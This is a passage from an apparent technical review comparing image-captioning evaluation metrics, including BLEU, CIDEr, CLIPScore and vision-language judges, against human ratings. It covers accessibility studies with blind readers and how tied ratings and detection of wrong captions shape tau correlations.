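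| Metric | Precision | Recall | Total | Total, machine captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCLIPScore | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| RefCLIPScore without the image | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CIDEr | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| BLEU | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

CLIPScore agrees with human judgement more than CIDEr does because its correlation with recall is more than twice as high, although its correlation with precision is slightly lower. Removing the image from RefCLIPScore similarly improves its agreement on precision but more than halves its agreement on recall. CLIP probably helps with recall because it can reward captions for important details, such as a rainbow, that the references leave out.

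ROUGE-L takes the best match among the references, which may also weaken its agreement with human judgements of recall. But RefCLIPScore also takes the best match, so this can't explain the whole difference.

CLIPScore's lead over CIDEr also depends on the human captions. When Kasai and colleagues left them out, CIDEr's correlation with the total rose to 0.33 while CLIPScore's stayed at 0.32, so the two metrics did about equally well overall on machine captions. Although CLIPScore ranks the human captions first, its margin over VinVL-large is tiny compared with the raters'.

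These results rest on the judgement of four people, none of whom had low vision, about what is important in a picture. Kasai and colleagues chose to weight precision and recall equally, and they point out that other uses may need different weights. Only two captions in the original study lost points for not being concise, both written by people. Conciseness would probably matter more today because newer models write longer captions.

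### Captions for someone who cannot see the picture

Which details matter in a caption depends on whether it replaces a picture or accompanies it. In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) collected 96,918 Wikipedia images, each with a description for people who can't see it and a caption printed beneath. The description of one photograph in the article on bananas mentions several bunches in a grocery store, while the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main kind sold worldwide. Both suit their purpose, but a judge asked whether the text describes the picture would give the caption a lower score.

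COCO and Flickr8k contain descriptions in this sense, but their writers saw each picture without the article or web page where a reader might find it, and had to guess what that reader would want to know. Research with blind and low-vision people, which *Concadia* cites, suggests that a description of politicians in a news photograph should name them. COCO's instructions forbade names, so such a description would match the COCO references less well.

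In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) put the same images into different Wikipedia articles to see how much context matters. One picture shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A description of the gazebo's roof helps in the article on gazebos, but not in the one on sculpture.

Sixteen blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people read the articles and rated 68 descriptions. They judged overall quality, how well they could imagine the picture, whether the details were relevant, whether there were too many irrelevant ones, and how well the image fitted the article. In both groups, overall ratings depended on being able to imagine the picture and on relevance to the article. The two mattered about equally to blind or low-vision participants, with regression coefficients of 0.42 and 0.44 respectively.

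Blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants did not. The blind participants' preference conflicts with popular guidelines that recommend short descriptions. The two groups' ratings were correlated on every question, but the difference over length suggests that sighted people's ratings can't simply replace those of blind readers.

CLIPScore had almost no correlation (0.08) with the blind participants' overall ratings. Its average fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when Kreiss and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the images, so it was still sensitive to wrong descriptions. Among descriptions written for the right image, however, a higher score did not reliably indicate a more useful description.

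SPURTS, a metric that scores only the wording of a description, correlated with the blind participants' overall ratings, but mostly because it gives longer texts higher scores. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in their ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%.

Kreiss and colleagues then changed CLIPScore to reward a description for resembling the article and for capturing what the image adds. The correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.14 to 0.33 for sighted participants who had seen the image, and from 0.08 to 0.20 for blind participants. With only 68 descriptions, a correlation of 0.20 could easily be due to chance, so the improvement for blind participants is promising but uncertain.

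The study focused on reference-free metrics and doesn't establish how well BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr would do. Kreiss and colleagues note that reference-based scores could reflect the context if the reference writers had seen it. The people who wrote standard references like COCO's had not, so overlap scores based on those references can't reflect what a reader needs from a picture in a particular article.

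Someone walking down a street needs different information again. An, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, studied descriptions meant to help people get around, mainly using photographs of Korean streets and buildings. "A car is parked on the right side of the street" would be a good COCO caption, but it doesn't tell a blind pedestrian how far away the car is.

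In the main round of the study, six participants rated descriptions on overall quality and on whether they reduced fear, were sufficient, were concise and contained information that couldn't be acted on. Participants differed widely on what was sufficient or concise. An and colleagues report that existing metrics do not capture these preferences adequately, and they trained a new metric on data based on the participants' feedback.

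Studies like these measure satisfaction more directly than the large rating collections, but they are small. An and colleagues had eight participants over two rounds. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) had 12, and compares descriptions made with and without information from the surrounding web page.

Satisfaction is also not enough, because a reader who can't see the picture may be pleased with a detailed description that is false. For this reason, Kreiss and colleagues asked their sighted participants to report false statements. In the second round of the navigation study, preferences depended on whether a person had verified the description's accuracy. A full test therefore needs a reader who can judge whether the description helps and someone who can check it against the picture.

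### How often researchers ask people at all

From 2010 to 2014, every captioning paper in Berger and colleagues' survey included human evaluation. The proportion that did so began to fall in 2015, the year after COCO's release. Of the 314 papers they examined, 94 (30%) used human evaluation.

In these 94 papers, people most often chose between two captions or, almost as often, rated captions on a scale. In some, they answered yes-or-no questions. In others, they used a caption to find the right image or to answer questions about an image they couldn't see. These last two methods come closer to measuring usefulness because they test what a reader learns from the caption. But finding the right image may require only one distinctive detail, and the questions cover only what the researchers thought to ask.

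Only 19 of the 94 papers reported whether their results were statistically significant. Rating is expensive, so researchers usually have people judge only a small part of the test set, and a small lead for one system may be luck. Only six papers reported how well the annotators agreed. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether the annotators understood the question the same way.

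## Agreement with people on single captions

Researchers test how well a metric agrees with people by scoring captions with the metric that people have already rated, then comparing the two rankings. Hodosh and colleagues did this for BLEU and ROUGE in 2013, using Flickr8k captions that experts had rated from 1 to 4.

### The early studies

Hodosh and colleagues used the single-word versions of both metrics, because only 3.5% of all possible image-caption pairs in their test set had a BLEU-2 above zero. They turned the scores and the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts with cut-offs, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. They report the cut-offs that gave the best agreement, so the results flatter the metrics:

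| References used | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| All five captions written for the image | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Four, without the one in the retrieval pool | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| One of those four | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The retrieval systems chose from a pool that contained one of each image's own captions. If a system picked that caption and it was also a reference, the caption's BLEU-1 score was 1. A model that writes new sentences rarely gets this advantage, so the lower rows better indicate how the metrics would perform on its captions. Crowd workers' votes, by comparison, reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts. Hodosh and colleagues concluded that neither metric was suitable when the references didn't include the candidate.

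BLEU-1 was fairly reliable for a cruder task, ruling out captions that obviously belonged to other images. Hodosh and colleagues used it this way before paying crowd workers to judge the remaining captions. They stemmed the words, removed common ones and dropped every image-caption pair with a BLEU-1 below 0.25. This removed 86% of the million possible pairs of 1,000 images and 1,000 captions, but only 6.7% of the pairs with an average expert rating of at least 2⅔.

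A year later, Elliott and Keller compared the metrics' scores directly with the ratings, without cut-offs. They used 17,466 ratings from Flickr8k and about 2,040 ratings of captions that a computer had written by filling slots in a template. They also tested TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference, so a negative correlation is the desirable result. Spearman's rho was:

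| Metric | Flickr8k, captions by people | Captions by machine |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.524 | 0.233 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.435 | 0.188 |
| Smoothed BLEU | 0.429 | 0.177 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.345 | 0.097 |
| TER | −0.279 | −0.044 |

The metrics rank in the same order in both columns, but every correlation is much weaker for the machine captions. Elliott and Keller suggest that the smaller sample or the source of the captions could be responsible. Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because a small sample makes a correlation less certain but doesn't systematically lower it. Even if each caption's five ratings count as one, the random error is only about 0.05, while METEOR's correlation fell by 0.29. The source of the captions probably matters more. Some of the Flickr8k captions were exact copies of a reference, which the metrics could easily match. The machine captions also had only three references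 instead of five, and they all came from variants of one model, so they may have differed less in quality.

None of the metrics correlated significantly with people's ratings of the machine captions' grammar, even though BLEU's longer n-grams were meant to reflect fluency. By contrast, a 2009 study of computer-written weather forecasts by Reiter and Belz had found that metrics tracked fluency but not accuracy. Elliott and Keller note that the forecast study had far more judges for each text, and that the tasks may differ.

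CIDEr was not yet available for these tests. Vedantam and colleagues later compared its rho of 0.58 on Flickr8k with 0.56 for METEOR. They cited Elliott and Keller for the METEOR figure, but Elliott and Keller reported 0.524. The difference between the two METEOR figures is larger than CIDEr's lead of 0.02, so this comparison is weak evidence that CIDEr is better.

### Newer metrics for comparison

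More recent studies compare the overlap metrics with several alternatives:

- SPICE turns each caption into a graph of its objects, attributes and relations, then computes an F-measure from the parts that the graphs share.
- CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore are the image-based metrics from Kasai and colleagues' study. RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of the caption's similarity to the image and its similarity to the references.
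- MPNetScore represents each whole sentence as a vector and compares the candidate's vector with those of the references. It doesn't use the image.
- Polos uses the image, the candidate and the references. Its developers trained it to predict the human ratings in Polaris.
- A *vision-language judge* is a general model that looks at the image and the caption and returns a rating. FLEUR, for example, uses LLaVA, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

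A judge that simply writes "0.8" for many captions can't rank them. FLEUR therefore uses the probability the model assigns to every possible digit, not only the digit it would write. If p(i, j) is the probability of digit i at decimal place j, the score is

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{2} 10^{-j} \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i,j)$$

This separates two captions that would both get 0.8 if the model was more inclined towards 0.9 for one of them.

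### Results on five collections

Berger and colleagues ran all the metrics in their comparison themselves instead of copying published results. The table gives their correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. They used Pearson's correlation, the ordinary coefficient, for THumB, tau-b for Flickr8k-CF and tau-c for the other collections:

| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | Polaris | Flickr8k-CF | THumB |
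|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 45.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 46.2 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| ROUGE | 32.3 | 32.5 | 46.2 | 19.9 | 18.7 |
| METEOR | 41.8 | 39.0 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| CLIPScore | 51.4 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 34.4 | 31.9 |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 36.4 | 40.7 |
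| MPNetScore | 54.7 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 35.3 | 40.4 |
| Polos | 56.4 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 37.8 | 43.4 |

Among the four overlap metrics, CIDEr agrees best with people on every collection except Composite, where METEOR does. BLEU and ROUGE agree much less well than these two on most collections. BLEU-4 does worse than BLEU-1 on four of the five, although Elliott and Keller had found BLEU with longer n-grams clearly better. Smoothing may explain the difference, since Elliott and Keller used it and without it many single captions get a BLEU-4 of zero.

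The newer metrics' advantage depends on the captions. CLIPScore is far ahead of CIDEr on the four collections that include captions by people, but slightly behind it on Polaris, which contains the output of captioning models. Sarto and colleagues report the opposite order on Polaris, with 52.3 for CLIPScore and 52.1 for CIDEr, so the two are effectively level there. On Nebula, where machines also wrote most of the captions, they report 48.1 for CIDEr and 46.9 for CLIPScore. The same pattern fits Kasai and colleagues' result on THumB, where CLIPScore's lead disappeared once they removed the human captions.

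MPNetScore's results help explain why the overlap metrics do poorly. Like CIDEr, MPNetScore compares the candidate with the same references without using the image, but it scores 54.7 on Flickr8k-Expert, against 43.9 for CIDEr. Much of CIDEr's shortfall must therefore come from how it compares sentences, not from not using the image. Results for CLAIR, which uses the language model GPT-3.5 to compare the candidate with the references, support this. Sarto and colleagues report that CLAIR scores 61.0 on Composite, against 37.7 for CIDEr. Replacing words with vectors isn't always enough, though. BERTScore, which compares the individual words of two captions as vectors that depend on context, scores only 30.1 on Composite, slightly less than BLEU-4.

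Judges that see the image do better still on some collections. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate captions directly and obtained 54.3 on Flickr8k-Expert, 39.3 on Flickr8k-CF, 65.9 on Composite and 58.2 on Polaris. A LLaVA model they trained on human ratings and written explanations of those ratings did about as well as GPT-4o or better on every collection except Composite. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current judges may agree with people more closely.

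*BEiTScore* (2026), however, presents a smaller, more efficient judge that outperforms Kim and colleagues' on nearly all the collections. According to the paper, these collections mainly test whether a fairly short caption matches an image overall, so a high correlation on them isn't enough to show that a metric can assess captions in general.

### What a tau of 44 means

CIDEr's tau on Flickr8k-Expert is 43.9, or about 0.44. If there were no ties, this would be the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The two shares add up to 1, so the share in the right order would be

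$$\frac{1+\tau}{2} = \frac{1+0.44}{2} = 0.72$$

CIDEr would order 72% of pairs as people do, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same conversion, BLEU-4 would order 65% correctly and Polos 78%, so CIDEr improves on BLEU-4 by about as much as Polos improves on CIDEr.

The conversion is only approximate because human ratings contain many ties. With only four possible ratings, thousands of captions must share one, and there is no right order for two captions that people rated the same. Let C be the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. Tau-b and tau-c both start from C − D but divide it by different amounts:

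$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_h)(N-T_m)}}, \qquad \tau_c = \frac{2k\,(C-D)}{n^2\,(k-1)}$$

n is the number of captions and N is the number of pairs. T_h is the number of pairs with tied human ratings, and T_m is the number with tied metric scores. k is the number of different values among the human ratings or among the metric scores, whichever is smaller.

If captions are spread evenly over the four ratings, a tau-c of 0.44 means that the metric correctly orders 72% of the pairs that people rated differently. If half of the captions have the lowest rating and the other ratings have 25%, 15% and 10%, the same tau-c means about 75%. People then rated fewer pairs differently, so the metric has to order a larger share of them correctly to reach the same coefficient.

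Ties can also keep a perfect metric well below 1. Suppose people accept some of 100 captions and reject the rest. A metric gives every caption a different score and never places a rejected caption above an accepted one:

| Captions accepted | Tau without correction | Tau-b | Tau-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Zhang and colleagues found that almost nine-tenths of the captions in Flickr8k-CF have the lowest possible rating, so the dataset resembles the lower row. A metric without ties could probably reach a tau-b of at most 0.4 to 0.5 there. CIDEr's 24.6 on Flickr8k-CF is therefore better than it seems next to its 43.9 on Flickr8k-Expert, and GPT-4o's 39.3 may be close to the limit.

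For these reasons, it makes sense to compare metrics within a column of Berger and colleagues' table, but not one metric's results across a row. CIDEr's 52.1 on Polaris and 22.4 on THumB don't show that it is more than twice as good on Polaris. Besides the ties, the two collections differ in their coefficients, their questions and their mix of good and bad captions. A metric usually has a higher correlation on a collection with many hopeless captions than on one where all the captions are decent. Papers on new metrics often mix coefficients as well. *Rigel*, for example, uses Pearson's correlation for two collections of video captions, and tau-b with Spearman's rho for a third.

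People's inconsistency limits these correlations too. Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma (2024), in *VCRScore*, had four people rate 600 captions of COCO images and rate them again three months later. The tau between each person's first and second ratings was 0.73, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.46. No metric could match any of these raters perfectly both times. An average of several people's ratings is steadier and easier to predict, so the number of raters for each caption also affects how high a metric's correlation can be.

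### Two captions for the same image

Nearly all the pairs behind these coefficients consist of captions for different images. Someone choosing between two systems' captions for one photograph needs a metric to order captions for the same image. The pairs in PASCAL-50S test this, and Berger and colleagues repeated the test with five references per image, which is more typical than the 48 that Vedantam and colleagues used. The percentages of pairs ordered correctly were:

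| Metric | Two correct human captions, 48 references | The same, 5 references | Two machine captions, 48 references | The same, 5 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| ROUGE | 66.3 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 60.3 |
| METEOR | 65.2 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| CIDEr | 71.8 | 65.6 | 72.2 | 64.9 |

With five references, CIDEr agrees with people on about 65% of pairs of both kinds and no longer has a clear lead over METEOR. Berger and colleagues repeated the test with five random choices of references, and the results typically varied by one or two percentage points, more than the gap between the two metrics. With fewer references, CIDEr's accuracy falls by six or seven points and METEOR's by only one to two and a half. This fits their formulas, since CIDEr averages over the references and METEOR uses only the best match.

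SPICE had the highest correlation of the five older metrics on Flickr8k-Expert, but it got 49.5% of the machine pairs right, no better than guessing. MPNetScore got 71.9% of the human pairs and 79.0% of the machine pairs right, so better matching helps here too.

CLIPScore agreed with the workers on only 56.1% of the human pairs. The workers were judging similarity to a reference, and CLIPScore doesn't use references, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it picked worse captions.

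Results for PASCAL-50S also differ between papers. Kim and colleagues list 53.0% for CIDEr on pairs of correct human captions, while Berger and colleagues found 65.6%. For pairs of machine captions, the figures are nearly the same, at 64.5% and 64.9%. The random choice of references has too small an effect to explain the 12.6-point gap on human captions, so something else in the procedure must differ. A new metric's lead of a few points is therefore meaningful only if the researchers tested the other metrics in the same way.

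### Almost no correlation on film stills

The overlap metrics did much worse on GroundCap (Oliveira, Teodoro and de Matos, 2025), a collection of captions for still images from 77 films. Three people rated each caption from 1 to 5 on how well its tags pointed to the right objects, how fully it covered the detected objects, how accurate its description was, how good its language was, and how good it was overall. Some captions came from an automatic process, some were automatic captions that people had corrected, and others came from a model trained on both kinds.

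BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L had almost no correlation with any of the five ratings. The strongest Pearson correlations were −0.20, for METEOR and ROUGE-L with accuracy, so captions with more overlap tended to get slightly lower accuracy ratings. Spearman's rho for the same comparisons was −0.06 and −0.08, so a few extreme captions may have produced most of the negative trend.

The study's design made the test hard for these metrics. Each caption had a single reference, which is why Oliveira and colleagues left out CIDEr and SPICE. Two of the five ratings concerned tags that link words to objects in the image, which word overlap is not designed to assess. The people who corrected captions were told to keep the original structure where possible, so a corrected caption and a faulty one could share most of their words. The ratings also varied little between the three sources. Average overall quality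 ranged from 4.07 to 4.34, and average language quality was above 4.8 for all three.

The lack of variation can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o's ratings of the same kinds of caption had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with people's overall ratings. Its correlations ranged from 0.59 for language to 0.81 for pointing to the right objects. But GPT-4o had advantages, since Oliveira and colleagues gave it the image, the positions of the detected objects and examples of human ratings. GroundCap shows that overlap with one reference can be a very poor way to rate detailed captions of similar quality, but its results aren't a fair estimate of how well the metrics work on short captions with five references.

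### Combining the metrics

Captioning papers usually report several overlap metrics together. Berger and colleagues tested whether combining metrics is more reliable than using one. They took a weighted sum of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE, with the weights that best predicted the human ratings in the Polaris training set. The sum scored 43.7 on Flickr8k-Expert, slightly less than CIDEr alone, and 52.3 on Polaris, where CIDEr alone scored 52.1. The five metrics mostly make the same mistakes, so agreement among them adds little evidence that a caption is good.

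A more varied combination did help. Berger and colleagues started with 20 metrics and repeatedly added the one that most improved the prediction of ratings, stopping when the gain became negligible. Nine metrics remained. After rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, they fitted these weights:

| Metric | Weight |
|---|---|
| Polos | 0.55 |
| BLIP2Score | 0.40 |
| PACScore | 0.29 |
| Exact noun overlap | 0.08 |
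| BLEU-1 | 0.07 |
| Approximate verb overlap | 0.02 |
| ROUGE | −0.07 |
| CIDEr | −0.15 |
| RefCLIPScore | −0.17 |

BLIP2Score and PACScore compare the caption with the image, as CLIPScore does. The combination, called EnsembEval, had the highest correlation on all five collections, with 58.5 on Flickr8k-Expert and 46.6 on THumB. It beat the best single metric by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

Berger and colleagues looked at captions where the combination's score was closer to people's ratings than the scores of its parts were. Many of these captions mentioned something missing from the references. One correctly described a blanket that no reference mentioned, so Polos gave the caption a low score and BLIP2Score gave it a high one. People typically gave such captions middling ratings, and the combination's scores were also middling.

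The weight of −0.15 for CIDEr might suggest that a high CIDEr score is a bad sign. But CIDEr's own correlation with the ratings is positive on every collection. A weight in a combination like this reflects what a metric adds once the others are known, and closely related metrics can easily get weights with opposite signs. Suppose two metrics have correlations r₁ and r₂ with human ratings and r₁₂ with each other, with all scores on a standardized scale. The best weight for the second metric is

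$$w_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_1 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

If r₁ is 0.7, r₂ is 0.5 and r₁₂ is 0.8, the second metric gets a weight of −0.17, even though its scores rise with people's ratings. The first metric already contains most of the second's useful information, and subtracting a little of the second score cancels some of the errors they share.

Berger and colleagues give much the same explanation for their negative weights. RefCLIPScore has the most negative weight, although its correlation on Polaris is higher than CIDEr's. CIDEr also overlaps with Polos, which uses the references too. CIDEr has a higher correlation with human ratings than BLEU-1 on all five collections, so BLEU-1's small positive weight doesn't show that it is the better metric.

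## Spotting wrong captions and ranking acceptable ones

To get a high tau on collections such as Polaris or Flickr8k-Expert, a metric has to give low scores to captions that don't belong to the image and rank the rest by quality. Captions that don't belong are often obvious. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "a white toilet" for a photograph that a reference describes as "Pots and covered dishes setting a stove in a kitchen". People rated the caption 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. An overlap metric would also give it a low score, because it shares only the word "a" with the reference.

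Captions that fit the image are harder to judge. *Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) discusses the caption "a brown teddy bear sitting in a cardboard box". The references also mention other items in the box, and one adds that the box is outside on a curb. People rated the caption only 0.50, probably because it leaves out these details. Yet eight of its nine words occur in one of the references, so its single-word precision is 0.89.

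### Splitting tau into two parts

Zhang and colleagues show that tau-c is exactly the sum of a detection term and a ranking term. They divide the rated captions into those with the lowest possible rating and those with any higher rating. Two captions with the lowest rating are tied, so that pair doesn't count. Every other pair tests either whether the metric scores a lowest-rated caption below a better one, or whether it correctly orders two captions that are both above the lowest rating:

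$$\tau_c = w_{det}\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1) + w_{rank}\,\tau_c(A)$$

The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen lowest-rated caption scores lower than a randomly chosen caption from the rest, with ties counting as half. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, so 2 AUC − 1 is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The other quantity, τ_c(A), is tau-c computed on the captions above the lowest rating.

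The weights are

$$w_{det} = \frac{2m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{n_L\,n_A}{n^2}, \qquad w_{rank} = \frac{m\,(m_A-1)}{(m-1)\,m_A}\cdot\frac{n_A^2}{n^2}$$

Here n is the number of captions, of which n_L have the lowest rating and n_A a higher one. The captions have m different ratings, m_A of them above the lowest. The weights depend only on the human ratings, so they are the same for every metric.

Suppose people have rated five captions, and two invented metrics score them:

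| Caption | Human rating | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Metric X orders five of the six detection pairs correctly, and its only mistake is ranking B above C. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, and 2 AUC − 1 is 0.67. It also orders two of the three pairs among C, D and E correctly, so its τ_c(A) is 0.33. With a detection weight of 0.64 and a ranking weight of 0.32, its overall tau is 0.64 × 0.67 + 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.53.

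Metric Y puts the two lowest-rated captions at the bottom, so its AUC is 1. But it orders only one of the three remaining pairs correctly, so its τ_c(A) is −0.33. Its overall tau is 0.64 − 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.53, the same as the other metric's, although Metric Y scores the best caption below two worse ones.

### How much of each collection is detection

In the collections that researchers use to test metrics, detection usually counts for more than ranking:

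| Test set | Samples with the lowest rating | Detection weight | Ranking weight | Detection's share of the best metric's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 24% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 70% |
| Spica | 26% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 73% |
| Nebula | 26% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 68% |
| Composite | 28% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 0.65 | 0.16 | 86% |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | – | – | 97% |

Researchers use tau-b on Flickr8k-CF, and because tau-b also depends on ties in the metric's scores, Flickr8k-CF has no fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues calculated the last Flickr8k-CF figure directly from the correctly and wrongly ordered pairs.

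A sample in Polaris is a single rating, so a caption that eight people rated counts eight times. About 63% of the distinct captions in the test set have only one rating, which is nearly always the lowest. The others have about six ratings each. If each caption is counted once, most of the test set therefore consists of captions that got the lowest rating.

A metric that ranked every lowest-rated caption below all the others, but ordered the rest at random, would get a tau of about 45 on Polaris (correlations are again multiplied by 100), close to BLEU-1's 45.3. On Flickr8k-Expert, the same metric would get 65, more than the 59.9 of the best metric that Zhang and colleagues tested. A high tau on Flickr8k-Expert is therefore weak evidence that a metric can correctly rank two reasonable captions.

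The division is somewhat crude, because a caption rated above the lowest level may not be acceptable. In Flickr8k-Expert, for example, a caption rated 2 out of 4 still contains mistakes. The ranking term therefore covers both serious errors and small differences in detail.

### Where the overlap metrics fall behind

Zhang and colleagues re-ranked 33 metrics, 31 of them on Polaris. The table gives their results for the overlap metrics. For the correlations over all samples, the figures for BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr are Wada and colleagues', which Zhang and colleagues reproduced to within 0.1:

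| Metric | Polaris, tau over all samples | Polaris, rank over all samples | Polaris, rank above the lowest rating | Composite, tau over all samples | Composite, tau above the lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric | 60.5 | 1 | 1 | 66.3 | 53.4 |
| CIDEr | 52.1 | 26 | 23 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| METEOR | 51.2 | 27 | 19 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.3 | 29 | 26 | 32.4 | 30.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 46.3 | 30 | 28 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
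| BLEU-1 | 45.3 | 31 | 17 | 31.3 | 29.0 |

The best metric on Polaris is InternVL3.5-8B, an open vision-language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge without training it on human ratings. They gave it the image, the candidate caption and the references. On Composite, the best metric is Rigel, a judge trained on human ratings.

Among Polaris captions rated above the lowest score, BLEU-4 has a tau of 19.9 and the judge has 33.5. Zhang and colleagues measured how well people agree with one another by testing how well the average of a caption's other ratings predicted each individual rating, which gave a tau of 31.1. The judge can exceed that figure because a single rating is a noisy measure of what people think on average. BLEU-4 is 11 points below the human figure, which means that much of its disagreement with people has a cause other than inconsistent ratings.

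The formula also shows that BLEU-4 trails the judge by about seven points in detecting wrong captions and about seven in ranking acceptable ones. The judge has an AUC of 0.967 on Polaris, so detection supplies 42.2 of its 60.5 points and ranking supplies 18.3. For BLEU-4, ranking supplies about 10.9 points, which leaves 35.4 for detection.

Zhang and colleagues describe detection as nearly saturated because the metrics that don't rely on text overlap have AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97 on Polaris. But BLEU-4's 35.4 points correspond to an AUC of only about 0.89, which means it ranks a pair of captions, one from each group, in the wrong order about 11% of the time.

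A metric can do better than BLEU-4 without using the image. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to turn each candidate and its references into vectors, then measured the candidate's similarity to the nearest reference. On Polaris and Spica, this separated the captions whose only rating was the lowest from all the others with an AUC of 0.98. The references nearly always contain enough information to expose a mismatch, but BLEU-4 loses some of it because it gives many correct captions a score near zero.

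On PASCAL-50S, Wada and colleagues also found that the overlap metrics, given five references, agreed with human judgement on 91% to 98% of pairs in which one human caption belonged to another image, but on only 60% to 65% of pairs in which both human captions were correct.

Detecting wrong captions is harder in Composite. Applying the formula to the table gives AUCs of about 0.67 to 0.73 for the overlap metrics and 0.82 to 0.91 for the others. Since even the best metric is well short of perfect, the lowest-rated captions in Composite probably include more plausible descriptions with mistakes and fewer descriptions of a different picture.

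### Why BLEU-1 overtakes CLIPScore

BLEU-1 has the lowest overall correlation with human judgement of the 31 metrics on Polaris, but it ranks 17th when the lowest-rated captions are excluded. The reference-free CLIPScore correlates better than BLEU-1 over all samples on Polaris, Spica and Nebula, but worse on all three when the lowest-rated captions are excluded.

The reversal occurs because the metrics differ in how well they detect wrong captions. BLEU-1 ranks captions better than BLEU-4 on Polaris but has a lower overall tau, so it must be worse at detection, with an AUC no higher than about 0.88. CLIPScore's AUC is about 0.96, and this advantage in detection outweighs its weaker ranking in the overall tau.

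Zhang and colleagues suggest that BLEU-1 ranks acceptable captions better because the words of the references serve as anchors that make small differences visible. In the teddy bear example, a system that adds "outside on a curb" matches more words in a reference, but a metric that compares captions with the image may already give the shorter caption a nearly full score. CLIP was trained to distinguish texts that match an image from texts that don't, which did little to make it sensitive to how complete or well worded a matching text is.

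Adding references to CLIPScore supports this explanation. The resulting metric, RefCLIPScore, closes most or all of the gap with BLEU-1, as does RefPAC-S, a similar metric. Among Polaris captions rated above the lowest score, RefPAC-S ranks 18th, just behind BLEU-1, and RefCLIPScore ranks 21st. RefCLIPScore and CLIPScore use the same model, so a weak image encoder can't be the main cause of CLIPScore's low rank.

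References help judges in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues gave references to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, its overall tau on Polaris rose from 59.0 to 60.1 and its tau above the lowest rating rose from 30.7 to 32.8. The ranking term has a weight of 0.55, so the improvement in ranking is large enough to explain the whole gain. References didn't help InternVL on Flickr8k-Expert, where its overall tau was 55.4 with them and 55.9 without.

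The FOIL dataset pairs each true caption with one containing a single mistake. Wada and colleagues tested how often each metric scored the true caption higher. CLIPScore did so in 87.2% of cases. With one reference, CIDEr did so in 82.5% and BLEU in 66.5%. With four references, CIDEr reached 90.6%, BLEU 82.6% and RefCLIPScore 92.6%. A reference that names the right object can help a metric detect a wrong word that hardly changes how well the whole caption fits the image.

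Anchoring is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for BLEU-1's rise. Some of BLEU-1's success may come from its brevity penalty rather than from matching words, since the people who rated the captions in Polaris may also have marked short ones down for lack of detail.

The reversal also doesn't extend to the older collections. Among captions rated above the lowest score, BLEU-1 has a tau of 27.9 on Flickr8k-Expert, 29.0 on Composite and 23.1 on Flickr8k-CF. The lowest taus among metrics that don't rely on text overlap are about 42, 43 and 33, respectively. The difference may arise because models wrote most of the candidates in the recent collections. Many captioning models learn from COCO, so they tend to use the same words as its reference writers, and a missing word is then more likely to mean missing content. People vary their wording more, which makes the references less useful for comparison.

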